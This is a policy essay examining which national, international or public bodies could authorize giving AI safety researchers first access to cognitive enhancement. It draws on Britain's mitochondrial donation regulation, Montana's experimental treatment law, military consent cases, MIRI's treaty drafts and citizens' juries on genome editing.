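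The rider's future is uncertain again. In June, the House passed a bill that would renew it for fiscal 2027 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*), but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its funding bills only in mid-November. The government is running on a stopgap measure that lasts through December 11 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider presumably still applies. It would lapse if Congress left it out of the next funding law.

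*Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the start-up Origin Genomics thinks it may be time to reconsider the ban. Observers told Michigan Public (2025) that the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might lead to a change in the law. Ashley Smart, a journalist interviewed in *Why some researchers are editing human genes in embryos* (Hernandez, 2026), had heard estimates that the science would be ready in anywhere from a year or two to several decades, though more often in three to five years or longer.

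The rider doesn't cover implants or editing an adult's brain cells, so it would not stop a safety researcher from going first. It doesn't cover laboratory work on embryos either. Universities usually send such work to ethics committees, but Scientific American notes that no law requires this when the work is privately funded.

Congress is entitled to say no, and it has done so every year for a decade, but with very little discussion and by voice vote, which leaves no record of who was on which side. The rider also prevents American clinics from offering mitochondrial donation, a treatment that Britain allowed after years of public argument.

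### How Britain allowed mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry about 0.054% of its DNA. Nearly all the rest is in the nucleus. A mother with faulty mitochondria can pass on a severe or fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from her egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed.

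This is a treatment for disease, and the child it helps can't consent, so it differs from first access in important ways. It is still the fullest example of a country deciding in public whether to permit a new and irreversible change to human beings.

Parliament debated the principle in 2007 and 2008 and gave ministers the power to permit the technique later by regulation. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, then convened a panel of experts with no direct or commercial interest in the outcome. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the two proposed techniques were unsafe but recommended more experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reviewed the ethics in 2012. The HFEA consulted the public in 2012 and 2013, and the Department of Health did so in 2014 on draft regulations.

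The House of Commons voted on 3 February 2015, after debating for only 90 minutes. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2015), a site that reproduces parliamentary records, includes Robert Flello's objection that scientists had not finished the recommended safety tests. Jane Ellison, the health minister, replied that the panel thought some experiments could follow the vote. Other members pressed her on whether the techniques were genetic modification. She said they were not, under a working definition that counted only changes to nuclear DNA, although the HFEA had once described one of them as "genetically modifying a human embryo".

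The critics were right to worry about that definition, because it made the change sound smaller. The organizers of Asilomar had similarly kept their subject manageable by discussing only containment. But the British critics were present for the decision and could put their objections on the record and vote no. The general election three months later also let voters remove the people who had voted yes.

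The Commons approved the mitochondrial donation regulations by 382 votes to 128 (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation*, 2015). Three weeks later, a member of the House of Lords who said he favoured the treatment asked for a joint committee to report first on safety, legality and the key definitions (Parallel Parliament, 2015). The Lords rejected his motion by 280 votes to 48 (UK Parliament, *Lords discusses mitochondrial donation*, 2015).

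Even then, nobody could have the treatment without further approval. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (UK Government, 2015) barred clinics from relying on their existing licences and required the HFEA to issue a determination for each woman by name. The HFEA had to find a particular risk that her eggs or embryos would carry a mitochondrial abnormality, and a significant risk that a person with that abnormality would develop serious disease.

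Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* explains that the HFEA reconvened its panel before it would consider licensing any clinic. The HFEA accepted "cautious clinical use" of mitochondrial donation in 2016 and gave the first licence to a centre in Newcastle in 2017.

By 1 July 2025 the regulator had approved 35 patients for mitochondrial donation (HFEA, 2025). Doctors reported that month that eight of the 22 patients in their study had become pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and one was still pregnant. LabOnline's *Eight babies born in UK following mitochondrial donation* reports that the harmful mutations were undetectable or at low levels in the newborns' blood.

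Each step settled something different:

| Step | Who acted | Which decision it made |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reviews, 2011 to 2014 | Expert panel | None, but it advised on intervention |
| Ethics review and consultations, 2012 to 2014 | Nuffield Council, HFEA, Department of Health | None, but they gathered views on intervention |
| Votes on the regulations, 2015 | Both Houses of Parliament | Intervention, and priority for families facing serious mitochondrial disease |
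| Clinic licence, 2017 | HFEA | Intervention, at one named centre |
| Determination for each woman | HFEA committee | Selection |

Nobody had to decide what role the recipients would have, because babies have no duties. Deciding who got priority was also easy, since only families with the disease could use the treatment. But almost everyone could use more intelligence, so a legislature that reserved the twenty places for safety researchers would have to explain to cancer biologists and everyone else why one profession deserved them.

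The British procedure would otherwise transfer fairly well. A legislature could decide whether anyone may have the treatment and who goes first, then leave the choice of individuals to a regulator that can't change those rules. Under the 2015 regulations, a woman can't withdraw her consent to the use of her egg once the nuclear DNA has gone into the donor's egg. A law on enhancement could likewise set the last moment at which a volunteer may withdraw consent.

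### Montana licenses the clinic

Montana's elected legislature has given a much looser kind of permission. Under its *SB 535* (2025), the state health department licenses "experimental treatment centers" and must decide on each complete application within 90 days. A licensed centre can sell patients nearly any experimental drug that has been through a Phase I trial, according to Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State*. Supporters hope to attract medical tourists, especially people who want to live longer.

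A Phase I trial is mostly used to find a safe dose, often in a few dozen people. About nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I are never approved, many because they don't work.

The bill failed on its third vote in the state House, but lawmakers revived it and it then passed by a single vote (The Electric, *Morals in medicine*, 2025). In April 2026 the health department proposed 25 rules on matters such as staffing, treatment oversight and injury reporting. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) notes that the law itself lacked this detail.

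Denecke and Korpan's plan to start with patients would fit the Montana law well. After one Phase I trial in people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, a Montana centre might be able to offer the same treatment to a healthy safety researcher, because the state no longer limits experimental drugs to terminally ill patients. Federal restrictions on supplying unapproved drugs could still prevent this.

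The Montana legislature approved thousands of possible interventions at once without examining any of them. It left clinics and their customers to decide who gets enhanced and in what order, so the first person enhanced there might be a safety researcher or a rich man with no interest in AI safety. The law passed by only one vote, but that is still a majority, and Montanans can elect people to repeal it. But the vote was about sick people's freedom to take a risk, and it would be a stretch to read it as consent to anything the twenty might do.

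### Soldiers and consent

Military authority is the other weak route. During the 1991 Gulf War, the FDA let the Pentagon give troops a pill against nerve gas and a vaccine against botulism without their consent, although neither was approved for that use. Many veterans later fell ill, and some blamed the pill. Congress responded with a law that lets only the president waive a service member's consent to an investigational drug. The president must state in writing that asking for consent would not be in the interests of national security, and the waiver must relate to a particular military operation.

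A dispute about the anthrax vaccine tested this law. In 1998 the Pentagon began to require the vaccine, and hundreds of service members refused it. Some of them lost rank or left the forces. Six people then sued anonymously, arguing that the FDA had never properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax, the form an enemy would probably use.

In December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed with them and halted compulsory vaccination. He wrote that the government could not make troops serve as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs" without their consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA announced that the vaccine was effective against inhaled anthrax. Sullivan set that decision aside in 2004 because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment. After taking comments, the FDA reached the same conclusion in 2005, and the Pentagon resumed compulsory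 vaccination for many troops.

Six people with little power stopped a programme that covered much of the armed forces. Nobody could have done the same to a private donor. But their protection lasted only until the FDA properly approved the vaccine for that use. After that, a soldier who refused it was disobeying an order.

The same could happen with enhancement. A president would struggle to use the waiver for an alignment project in an office, since that is hardly a military operation. But if the FDA had fully approved an enhancement drug, commanders might not need a waiver. They could decide who took it, and they already decide what soldiers do afterwards. Commanders could therefore make all four decisions by giving orders. This would be faster, but it would leave the researcher with less say than any civilian volunteer.

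### When the state wants the researchers for itself

A government answers only to its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if twenty enhanced Americans helped build a superintelligence, 96% of those affected would have had no vote on it. A national prohibition, on the other hand, applies only within the country's borders. Progress Educational Trust notes that children had already been born after mitochondrial donation in Mexico, Ukraine and Greece, regardless of what the British regulator was doing.

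A government might also keep a security programme secret from its own citizens, who then couldn't hold anyone to account for it. US officials told even the vice president, Harry Truman, little about the atomic bomb during his nearly three months in that office. He received a full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president, and the first bomb fell on Japan that August.

Officials might see enhanced researchers as national property. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He then tried to return to China, but the American government kept him from leaving for five years. A senior Navy official thought he was worth several divisions of troops. After Qian left, he led China's missile programme. An enhanced alignment researcher would be far more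 valuable than Qian, and her government might never let her take a job abroad or share her results with foreigners who needed them.

The winning side could also choose people it expected to be loyal. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission stripped J. Robert Oppenheimer of his clearance after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The energy secretary voided that decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. AI safety depends on people who will say that a project should stop, and a government would be most tempted to exclude those people. Elections normally correct this kind of favouritism, but they might not if twenty enhanced researchers loyal to the government were helping it win.

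### What only a state can do

All of these objections are serious, and the last is probably the worst. But a developer could also work in secret, treat its staff as property and pick people who agree with it, and the public would have fewer ways to find out or object. Only states combine law, elections, courts and enforcement. In Britain, a doctor who puts an unauthorized embryo into a woman can go to prison for up to ten years, while the AI safety community could only stop inviting rule-breakers to its events.

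Governments therefore do better on legal power than any candidate so far. A legislature can create new powers, such as a right to limit how many copies of an emulation may run. Governments do well on answerability at home but badly abroad. A foreign government can protest or retaliate, but a Kenyan who objects to an American programme can't vote out the American government.

Whether a government is independent depends on which part of it decides. The members of Parliament who voted in 2015 were not competing for treatment, and neither was the HFEA. A defence ministry that wants the twenty researchers for its own projects has as much at stake as a developer, so the agency that selects them should not be the one that will employ them.

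Medical regulators are competent to judge the intervention, though they have never assessed one quite like it. Most governments would have to rely on AI developers and safety researchers, the people they are supposed to supervise, to understand the researchers' role. The British panel avoided a similar problem by excluding experts with a direct interest, which is harder when so many people in the field work for AI companies.

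A government can choose whether to publish the reasons for its decisions. The HFEA publishes its decisions, while the FDA keeps early applications confidential. A country with a confidentiality rule like the FDA's would have to change it for enhancement trials if it were serious about authorizing first access. Courts can hear appeals, as the anthrax case shows, unless the government persuades them that the matter is a state secret.

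Governments are strongest at enforcement, because they can close a clinic, cancel a licence or arrest someone. But they can't reverse an enhancement, and they might not be able to act against a researcher who had already moved abroad.

A medical regulator is the right body to approve the intervention, provided it does so openly. A legislature has a good claim to set priorities within its own country, and an independent regulator could then select the recipients, with advice from researchers who have given up any claim to a place. Deciding what role the twenty researchers should have is more difficult. A national law can bar them from a developer's models or require them to publish, and the country's citizens would have reason to accept it. But if their job is to build a superintelligence, one country's vote can't give them permission to take that risk for everyone else.

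## Could an international body authorize it?

If twenty enhanced researchers in California shaped how someone built the first superintelligence, a farmer in Bangladesh would be as exposed to the consequences, including the risk of death, as the researchers' neighbours. Bangladesh can ban a foreign drug or turn away a foreign surgeon, but it has no such defence against a foreign superintelligence. This is the best argument for an international decision, and it mainly concerns the researchers' role in developing superintelligence.

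### What existing bodies can do

The closest thing to an international law on enhancement is Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if the aim is not to change the genes of descendants.

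People usually cite Article 13 as a ban on heritable editing, but its limit on purposes also rules out Denecke and Korpan's plan to edit the brains of healthy researchers. In a treaty about medicine, "preventive" almost certainly refers to preventing disease, so it would be a stretch to apply the word to stopping AI from killing everyone. Calling the treatment an experiment would not exempt a clinic, since the Council of Europe has clarified that Article 13 covers research too.

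The convention binds only the 30 or so countries that have ratified it, which include France, Spain and Switzerland but not Britain, Germany, the United States or China. Each country has to set its own penalties, and no international inspectors visit clinics. Article 13 concerns only genes, so it would not stop a Spanish researcher from getting a brain implant or having herself emulated.

The World Health Organization's *Human Genome Editing* (2021) is a nonbinding framework from an expert committee that had no power to permit or forbid anything. It considers enhancement, including a hypothetical case of editing to improve athletic ability. Lowry's *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance* (2021) reports that the panel stressed fair access to gene editing's benefits around the world, which is hard to reconcile with giving one profession first access.

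In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, including implants, that applies to healthy people as well as patients. It advises against non-medical use in children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity, which would help protect a safety researcher with an implant. It also recommends that governments regulate enhancement, but they are not required to.

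The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 members summarize evidence and may not tell governments what to do. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military AI and have no mandate to deal with enhanced people.

The United States, where OpenAI, Merge Labs and Neuralink are based, is also pulling away from these bodies. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 and is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December. It also voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members.

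No international body can license an operation on a particular person. The European Commission can approve a gene therapy for sale throughout the European Union, but national authorities decide whether a trial may take place. The closest thing to an individual international permit is in sport, where an athlete who needs a banned drug can ask her sport's international federation for an exemption. She has to show that the drug will probably do no more than return her to normal health, and the World Anti-Doping Agency can overturn the federation's decision. So international officials can judge individual medical cases, but under these rules they must refuse enhancement.

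### The 2020 commission's design

The most detailed plan for an international body of this kind concerns heritable editing. After He Jiankui's experiment, the American academies of medicine and science and Britain's Royal Society convened a commission with members from ten countries. Its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), proposed dividing the work as follows:

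- An International Scientific Advisory Panel would follow the science, judge whether laboratory results were good enough for a particular use, and review what happened to any children.
- A separate international body would consider each new class of use. It would define the class, hold public discussions about the social issues, recommend whether to allow it, and set out the steps from laboratory to clinic. Besides scientists and ethicists, its members would include representatives of groups the new use might affect.
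- A reporting system would let a researcher raise concerns about work in her own country or another one. It would pass them to the national authorities and make them public.
- Each country would decide for itself whether to permit anything, after a public debate. A country without competent regulators should not allow heritable editing at all.

This was much more concrete than the 2015 summit's call for a broad consensus. The commission would also limit the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples who had almost no other way to have a healthy child of their own. It found no responsible route to enhancement, because a change that helps in one respect may raise the risk of a disease and the public would be especially hard to persuade.

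The commission left the editing of adults to national regulators. It reasoned, in its report's chapter on governance, that such editing affects only the patient's own cells, so the harms and benefits fall largely on her and she can weigh them herself. Heritable editing affects people not yet born, so the National Academies speak of a "collective interest of humanity" in it. First access doesn't fit this division. A safety researcher's children wouldn't inherit an edit to her brain, but if she used her new abilities to help build a superintelligence, all of humanity would have an interest in it.

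The design would suit enhancement well. Each country would have only a few patients, so a scientific panel could spot a rare side effect sooner by pooling their results. The separate body could treat enhancing a healthy adult as one new class of use, and letting enhanced people work on superintelligence as another. It could then recommend the surgery without also recommending the work.

But a government could ignore any recommendation it disliked, and patients could then travel there for treatment. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Panama explicitly prohibit editing adults' genes for enhancement, but their bans don't stop citizens from going to foreign clinics. Something similar has already happened with mitochondrial donation. In 2026, a STAT investigation found that clinics in countries without rules routinely sell it to foreigners, often for purposes well beyond the disease Britain's Parliament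 intended it for.

Neither of the commission's two bodies exists yet. When South Africans met in November 2026 to discuss whether their country should ever allow heritable editing, they had no international recommendation to consult.

### Inspectors who don't choose the scientists

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much more power than an advisory panel. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to let the agency check. Inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and study camera footage. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites more than 700 monitored facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its promise, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

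National regulators license nuclear reactors, and universities and companies hire their own staff. The IAEA does not decide who may become a nuclear physicist. A similar agency for enhancement could check that a clinic had treated only the twenty people its government had approved, but it would have no say in choosing them.

Checking would also be harder than it is for uranium, which stays in a sealed container, because enhanced researchers can travel. Inspectors could trace implants by their serial numbers, but an edit to brain cells might be undetectable without a sample of brain tissue, and nobody should have to give one to prove they aren't enhanced. Inspectors would do better to monitor the few suppliers and surgeons capable of the work.

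A determined country can still refuse to cooperate. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea because it suspected the country had secretly made plutonium. North Korea refused, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspection had at least given other governments years of warning. Such a warning might be worth less if a country had secretly enhanced people who could outthink everyone who received it.

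The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a precedent for giving a few parties something denied to everyone else. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament and to help others use nuclear power. India refused to sign and has always called the arrangement discriminatory. If governments agreed that twenty safety researchers could have abilities forbidden to everyone else, they would face the same complaint. They would need to offer something in exchange, such as a date after which other people could have the treatment, and keep that promise better than the nuclear powers have kept theirs.

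### When a treaty has already halted AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want enhancement to follow a shutdown of frontier AI development. In that case, an international agency with inspectors, a budget and control over AI research might already exist when the first volunteer was enhanced, and it would seem a natural body to authorize first access.

MIRI has published two versions of a treaty that would create an international body. The draft accompanying its book would set up an International Superintelligence Agency open to all countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would instead start with a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries would join.

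| | Treaty draft for the book | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the members elect | The United States and China at first |
| How the council decides | Usually by majority, with one vote each | Both must agree |
| Who can amend the treaty | All member countries, and any one can block a change | The council, by consensus |
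| Clause on human enhancement | None | None |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which goes through all fifteen articles of the later draft, doesn't mention enhancement either. Both drafts let the agency grant exceptions to the limits on AI training for medical technology. The agency could therefore permit a large biology model that helped scientists design a treatment, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares like, but it could not approve giving the treatment to anyone.

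The drafts may cover emulation unintentionally. They define AI as a "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which fairly describes an emulated researcher. They define superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a large team of fast emulations might meet that definition.

The research behind emulation could be restricted too. The book's draft restricts work on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues name connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, among the fields the agency might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

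The agency would also be in a good position to detect emulations. By one common estimate, simulating a human brain in moderate detail would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, though other estimates are thousands of times higher or lower. An H100, the benchmark chip in both drafts, performs about 10¹⁵, so one emulation would need roughly 1,000 of them. The drafts would put any cluster of more than 16 under inspection. An agency designed to stop AI would therefore have considerable control over emulation as a route to first access, but almost none over the other routes.

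The agency's main power over researchers with edited brains or implants would be to restrict their work. Both drafts forbid every member country to develop superintelligence "by any means", and neither makes an exception for unusually intelligent people. If the team that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind did its job, it would break the treaty that their own institute wrote. The twenty could still think about alignment and study existing models. But they would need the agency's approval, or at least have to report to it, before training a model of even moderate size, and its research division could ban a line of work.

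Eventually somebody would have to decide whether to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the first superintelligence. By then the enhanced researchers would probably lead that field, so governments would be asking them whether it was safe to proceed with a project that the researchers themselves expected to run.

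Breaking the rule against judging one's own cause is most dangerous here, because competent outsiders would be hard to find. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but not whether the theorem captures what people want from a superintelligence. The agency could get some protection by having countries that distrust one another choose separate teams, and by requiring the teams to criticize each other's work. The teams might still share a mistake, or find that they had more in common with one another than with the governments that chose them.

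Governments could later give the agency power over enhancement by amendment. This would be very hard under the book's draft, because a single country could block the amendment. The later draft would make it too easy, since the United States and China could approve it by themselves with only about a fifth of the world's people.

MIRI has a good reason for leaving enhancement out. It says countries can stop the race without agreeing on a positive plan for the future, which would be a difficult additional step. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise offer to work with people who dislike enhancement. A government that thought enhancement was wicked might refuse to sign a treaty that licensed it, and in their view stopping the race matters far more than providing enhancement. The drafters could still add a sentence saying that enhanced people must obey the same limits on AI research as everyone else. This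 would not commit anyone to approving of enhancement, and it would settle part of the question of role before anyone had a stake in the answer.

### Votes, vetoes and delay

International bodies represent governments, many of which don't represent their people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimated that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. When a dictator's ambassador votes for enhancement, the people he claims to represent haven't consented to it. A conference with one vote per country also gives Tuvalu's 10,000 people as much weight as India's 1.4 billion.

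But a decision by the United States alone would leave people in every other country with no representative at all. An international vote would at least include the elected governments of India, Indonesia and Brazil. It wouldn't amount to global democracy, but Buchanan and Keohane's standard doesn't require that.

Much of the danger from undemocratic votes would disappear if enhanced researchers needed two approvals for any work on superintelligence, one from their own country's legislature and one from the international body. Autocracies could then help block or limit the work, but they could not impose it on a democracy that had refused. They might still trade their votes for something unrelated, such as the end of sanctions.

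A veto for the great powers is harder to accept, but it is also harder to avoid. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let the other's enhanced scientists work on superintelligence merely because a majority of smaller countries approved, so a rule without a veto might soon collapse. A veto that can only block action would also do less harm here than it often does at the Security Council, where deadlock may allow a war to continue. If the two powers deadlocked over enhancement during a halt, the twenty would have to wait.

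Agreement between the great powers could be more worrying than deadlock. They might split the twenty places among themselves, and each might send people it considered loyal. The International Space Station works in a similar way. Each partner nominates its own astronauts, the partners divide the flights roughly according to what they contribute, and every astronaut must follow a code of conduct that all the partners have approved. This has worked well for more than 25 years, despite a war in Europe. Sharing out enhancement this way would be riskier because it could give the people chosen more power, whereas astronauts gain none from going to space and countries that contributed nothing to the station have lost little.

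International agreement is also slow. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* (2022), the Council of Europe's bioethics committee started to examine gene editing in 2015, decided in June 2021 not to change Article 13, and presented its clarifications to ministers in September 2022. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. For example, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took effect less than 16 months after countries agreed to it in 1987.

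Delay is a serious objection to seeking an international decision on whether to halt AI. If a halt is already in place, though, the project could take two or three years to negotiate first access internationally, so delay is a much weaker objection.

### What the six tests favour

No existing international body has legal power over any route to enhancement except gene editing. The Oviedo Convention can forbid gene editing for enhancement in some countries, but no body can approve it internationally. A treaty could create the power to approve enhancement, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear inspections.

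An international body would be answerable to more of the people affected than any national government, though only weakly. A Kenyan voter can help vote out her president, who can instruct an ambassador with one vote among nearly 200. That gives her much less control than if she could vote out the body's officials, but more than she has over a decision made in Washington.

An international body's independence would depend on who selected the researchers. Delegates from countries that hoped to employ them would have an interest in the outcome, so they should not make the selection. The 2020 commission's scientific panel would be a better choice because it includes independent experts. It would also be competent to judge medical evidence. An agency enforcing a halt would probably understand AI better than most national governments do.

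The commission's design also does well on public reasons, since it calls for open discussion and published recommendations. The treaty drafts do badly. Under the later draft, the agency would keep the details of its tests on AI models secret by default. Only governments could bring a dispute, so a researcher whose work the agency banned, or a citizen who thought it had allowed too much, would have to persuade a government to bring one for them.

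The World Health Organization cannot close a clinic, and neither could an agency set up to halt AI. The agency could get chips switched off, call for sanctions and, in an emergency, support an attack on a data centre. These powers are strong against a company or an emulation, but not much use against an enhanced person who needs only a notebook to work. They also can't undo her treatment.

An international body therefore has no good claim to approve the surgery or pick the patients, because national regulators can do both better and more openly. It could reasonably demand a say in priority to the extent of preventing one country's researchers from getting every place, but it has no special insight into whether AI safety researchers should go before cancer biologists. Its strongest claim is over the role of enhanced researchers. If they want to build a superintelligence, or to advise that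 the world is ready for one, a body that includes other countries should have to agree first. No existing body has that power, and neither of MIRI's drafts sets out how a body would use it.

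## How could the public give or refuse its consent in time?

Voters choose a government every few years on dozens of issues at once, and hardly anyone will base their vote on who gets twenty places in an enhancement clinic. An elected government therefore can't assume that its voters want safety researchers enhanced first. It would have to ask them separately, through a survey, a citizens' assembly or a referendum.

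### What Americans told Pew

In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Pew's *AI and Human Enhancement* reports that 56% thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society, 13% thought it would be a good idea, and 31% were not sure. Only 20% wanted a chip themselves. Medical uses were far more popular, with 77% in favour of implants that help paralysed people move.

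Of those surveyed, 59% expected brain chips to lead to innovation and problem-solving, which is somewhat encouraging for the proposers. But only 24% thought the chips would improve people's judgment, and 31% expected them to make it worse. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on better judgment, since they want researchers who notice when they are rationalizing.

When Pew asked who should play a major role in setting standards for the chips, 65% chose the people receiving them and 64% chose the doctors implanting them. Fewer chose the manufacturers (46%) or federal agencies (44%). Respondents were probably thinking of ordinary patients, so this is weak evidence that the public would support letting twenty researchers write their own rules.

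Polls are also easy to misreport. In a Pew survey, 59% of Americans said an off switch would make widespread use of brain chips more acceptable to them. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported that six in ten would consider having a chip if they could turn it on or off, but people can find widespread use more acceptable and still refuse a chip themselves.

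In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 adults, reported by UPI (2016), 69% were worried about brain chips and 34% were enthusiastic, so at least a few people must have felt both ways.

Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* (2024) still relied on the 2021 answers. Pew collected them a year before ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence of how people would now weigh a brain implant against the danger from AI.

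Even a new poll would neither authorize first access nor rule it out. Pew asked about widespread use, not whether twenty safety researchers may go first. Only 5% of respondents had heard a lot about the idea, and none could question a surgeon or hear from a cancer biologist before answering. Nobody had promised to act on the result. Still, a government that went ahead against a clear majority would owe the public an explanation.

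### Two juries on genome editing

A citizens' assembly gives people the time and information that a poll does not. Organizers choose members at random, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members hear evidence, question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version. The Cambridge board of 1976 worked much the same way, except that the city appointed its members.

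Australia held a four-day jury on human genome editing in Canberra in June 2021. Nicol, Paxton, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Genome Editing*, describe how they mapped the range of opinion in the country, then chose 23 people who reflected both that range and the population. The jurors heard from seven experts and discussed the conditions under which such editing might be acceptable.

Most of the jurors wanted to limit editing to relieving suffering, improving quality of life and reducing deaths in childhood. They also wanted it to go to the people most in need. Those principles leave little room for editing the brains of healthy researchers, though "quality of life" could be interpreted broadly enough to allow it.

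Two jurors presented the findings to a group of medical science policymakers, according to the Australian Department of Health's *Is human gene editing good for our health?*. The University of Canberra, which helped run the jury, says government agencies received its report well. Nicol and colleagues are more modest and write that the outcomes of such exercises "should not be seen as decisive".

The British jury of September 2022 was unusual because all 21 members had a genetic condition or a close relative with one. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) explains that patient groups advertised the places and 95 eligible people applied. The organizers drew 24 names at random, in rounds that favoured groups they wanted to include, such as people who had considered testing their embryos. Three people withdrew because of illness, and the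 rest received £800 each for four days' work.

The jury voted 17 to 4 that the government should, in some circumstances, consider allowing embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. It attached 15 recommendations, including public funding and a rule limiting editing to cases with no alternative. It also opposed any use for enhancement.

The organizers chose patients because patients would be offered embryo editing if it became legal. That is a reasonable way to learn what patients want, but a jury on first access chosen the same way would consist of safety researchers, who would be deciding whether their own group should have priority. That jury should be drawn from the whole population, excluding applicants and their colleagues.

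Little followed from the British vote. No public body had commissioned the jury, and Curato, Parry and van Dijk note in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* (2023) that nobody expected an official response. In November 2023, the HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) recommended against permitting embryo editing in treatment at that time because questions of safety and ethics were unresolved. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 11 March 2026* (2026) show that the regulator was still discussing changes to fertility law with the health department.

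### Who writes the question, and who has to answer

The organizers of a citizens' jury strongly influence its answer. Some British jurors asked whether their question pushed them towards yes. The jury had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which the government should consider changing the law, so anyone who could imagine a single exception had to agree. The organizers also told jurors to assume that editing would one day be perfectly accurate, which removed one of the strongest reasons to say no.

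The project's leader told the jurors that enhancement was not under discussion, so they rejected it without hearing a proper case for it. Their rejection is therefore weaker evidence against enhancing safety researchers than it first appears.

The jurors resisted some of this framing. By arguing about the wording, they gained the freedom to add conditions on matters outside the question, such as unequal access to health care. But Curato and colleagues saw jurors from ethnic minorities struggle to get others to take up that subject. Most jurors thought the process was fair, though one felt silenced.

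A jury on the twenty places could avoid the worst of these problems. The organizers could ask "Who, if anyone, should go first?" instead of "Are there any circumstances in which safety researchers should go first?", and let the jurors call their own witnesses and change the question. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) propose a global assembly on genome editing, with an advisory committee drawn from the relevant interests and experts to make sure that members receive balanced information. A similar committee for first access should include people who think the danger from AI is exaggerated.

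Another objection is that governments can ignore the answer. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter". He later rejected some of them, and his government weakened others.

It would be worse if governments had to follow the assembly's recommendations. Twenty-three people chosen by lot have no more right to bind a country than twenty-three scientists do, and voters can't remove them afterwards. A government could instead promise to reply in public by a fixed date and to put the main recommendation to a vote. Ireland did something like this with abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens took up the subject in November 2016 and recommended a constitutional change the following April. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. Because the public was free to reject the assembly's advice, the result counts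 as the public's consent.

The Irish process took about 18 months. An international assembly can be faster, at least if it only gives advice. In September 2025, organizers of an assembly on food and climate used an algorithm to pick points on a world map from which to recruit members. Democracy Without Borders (2026) reports that 105 people from more than 60 countries then met online twice a week for seven weeks. They had 22 recommendations ready to present in London by June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). The whole process took about nine months, though no government had agreed to follow the recommendations.

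### If there is no time

Someone who expects superintelligence within three years may think that nine months of discussion could get everyone killed. Governments already have ways to act faster than their ordinary rules allow. A law that Congress passed in 2004 lets the FDA authorize unapproved medical products in an emergency, in roughly these steps:

1. A cabinet secretary finds that there is an emergency, or a serious threat of one, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
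2. The health secretary declares that this justifies the emergency use of a type of product, such as vaccines.
3. The FDA examines a particular product. It must find that the agent can cause a serious disease, that the product may be effective against it, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available.
4. The FDA sets conditions on who may give the product and who may receive it. Recipients should normally learn that it is unapproved and that they may refuse it.
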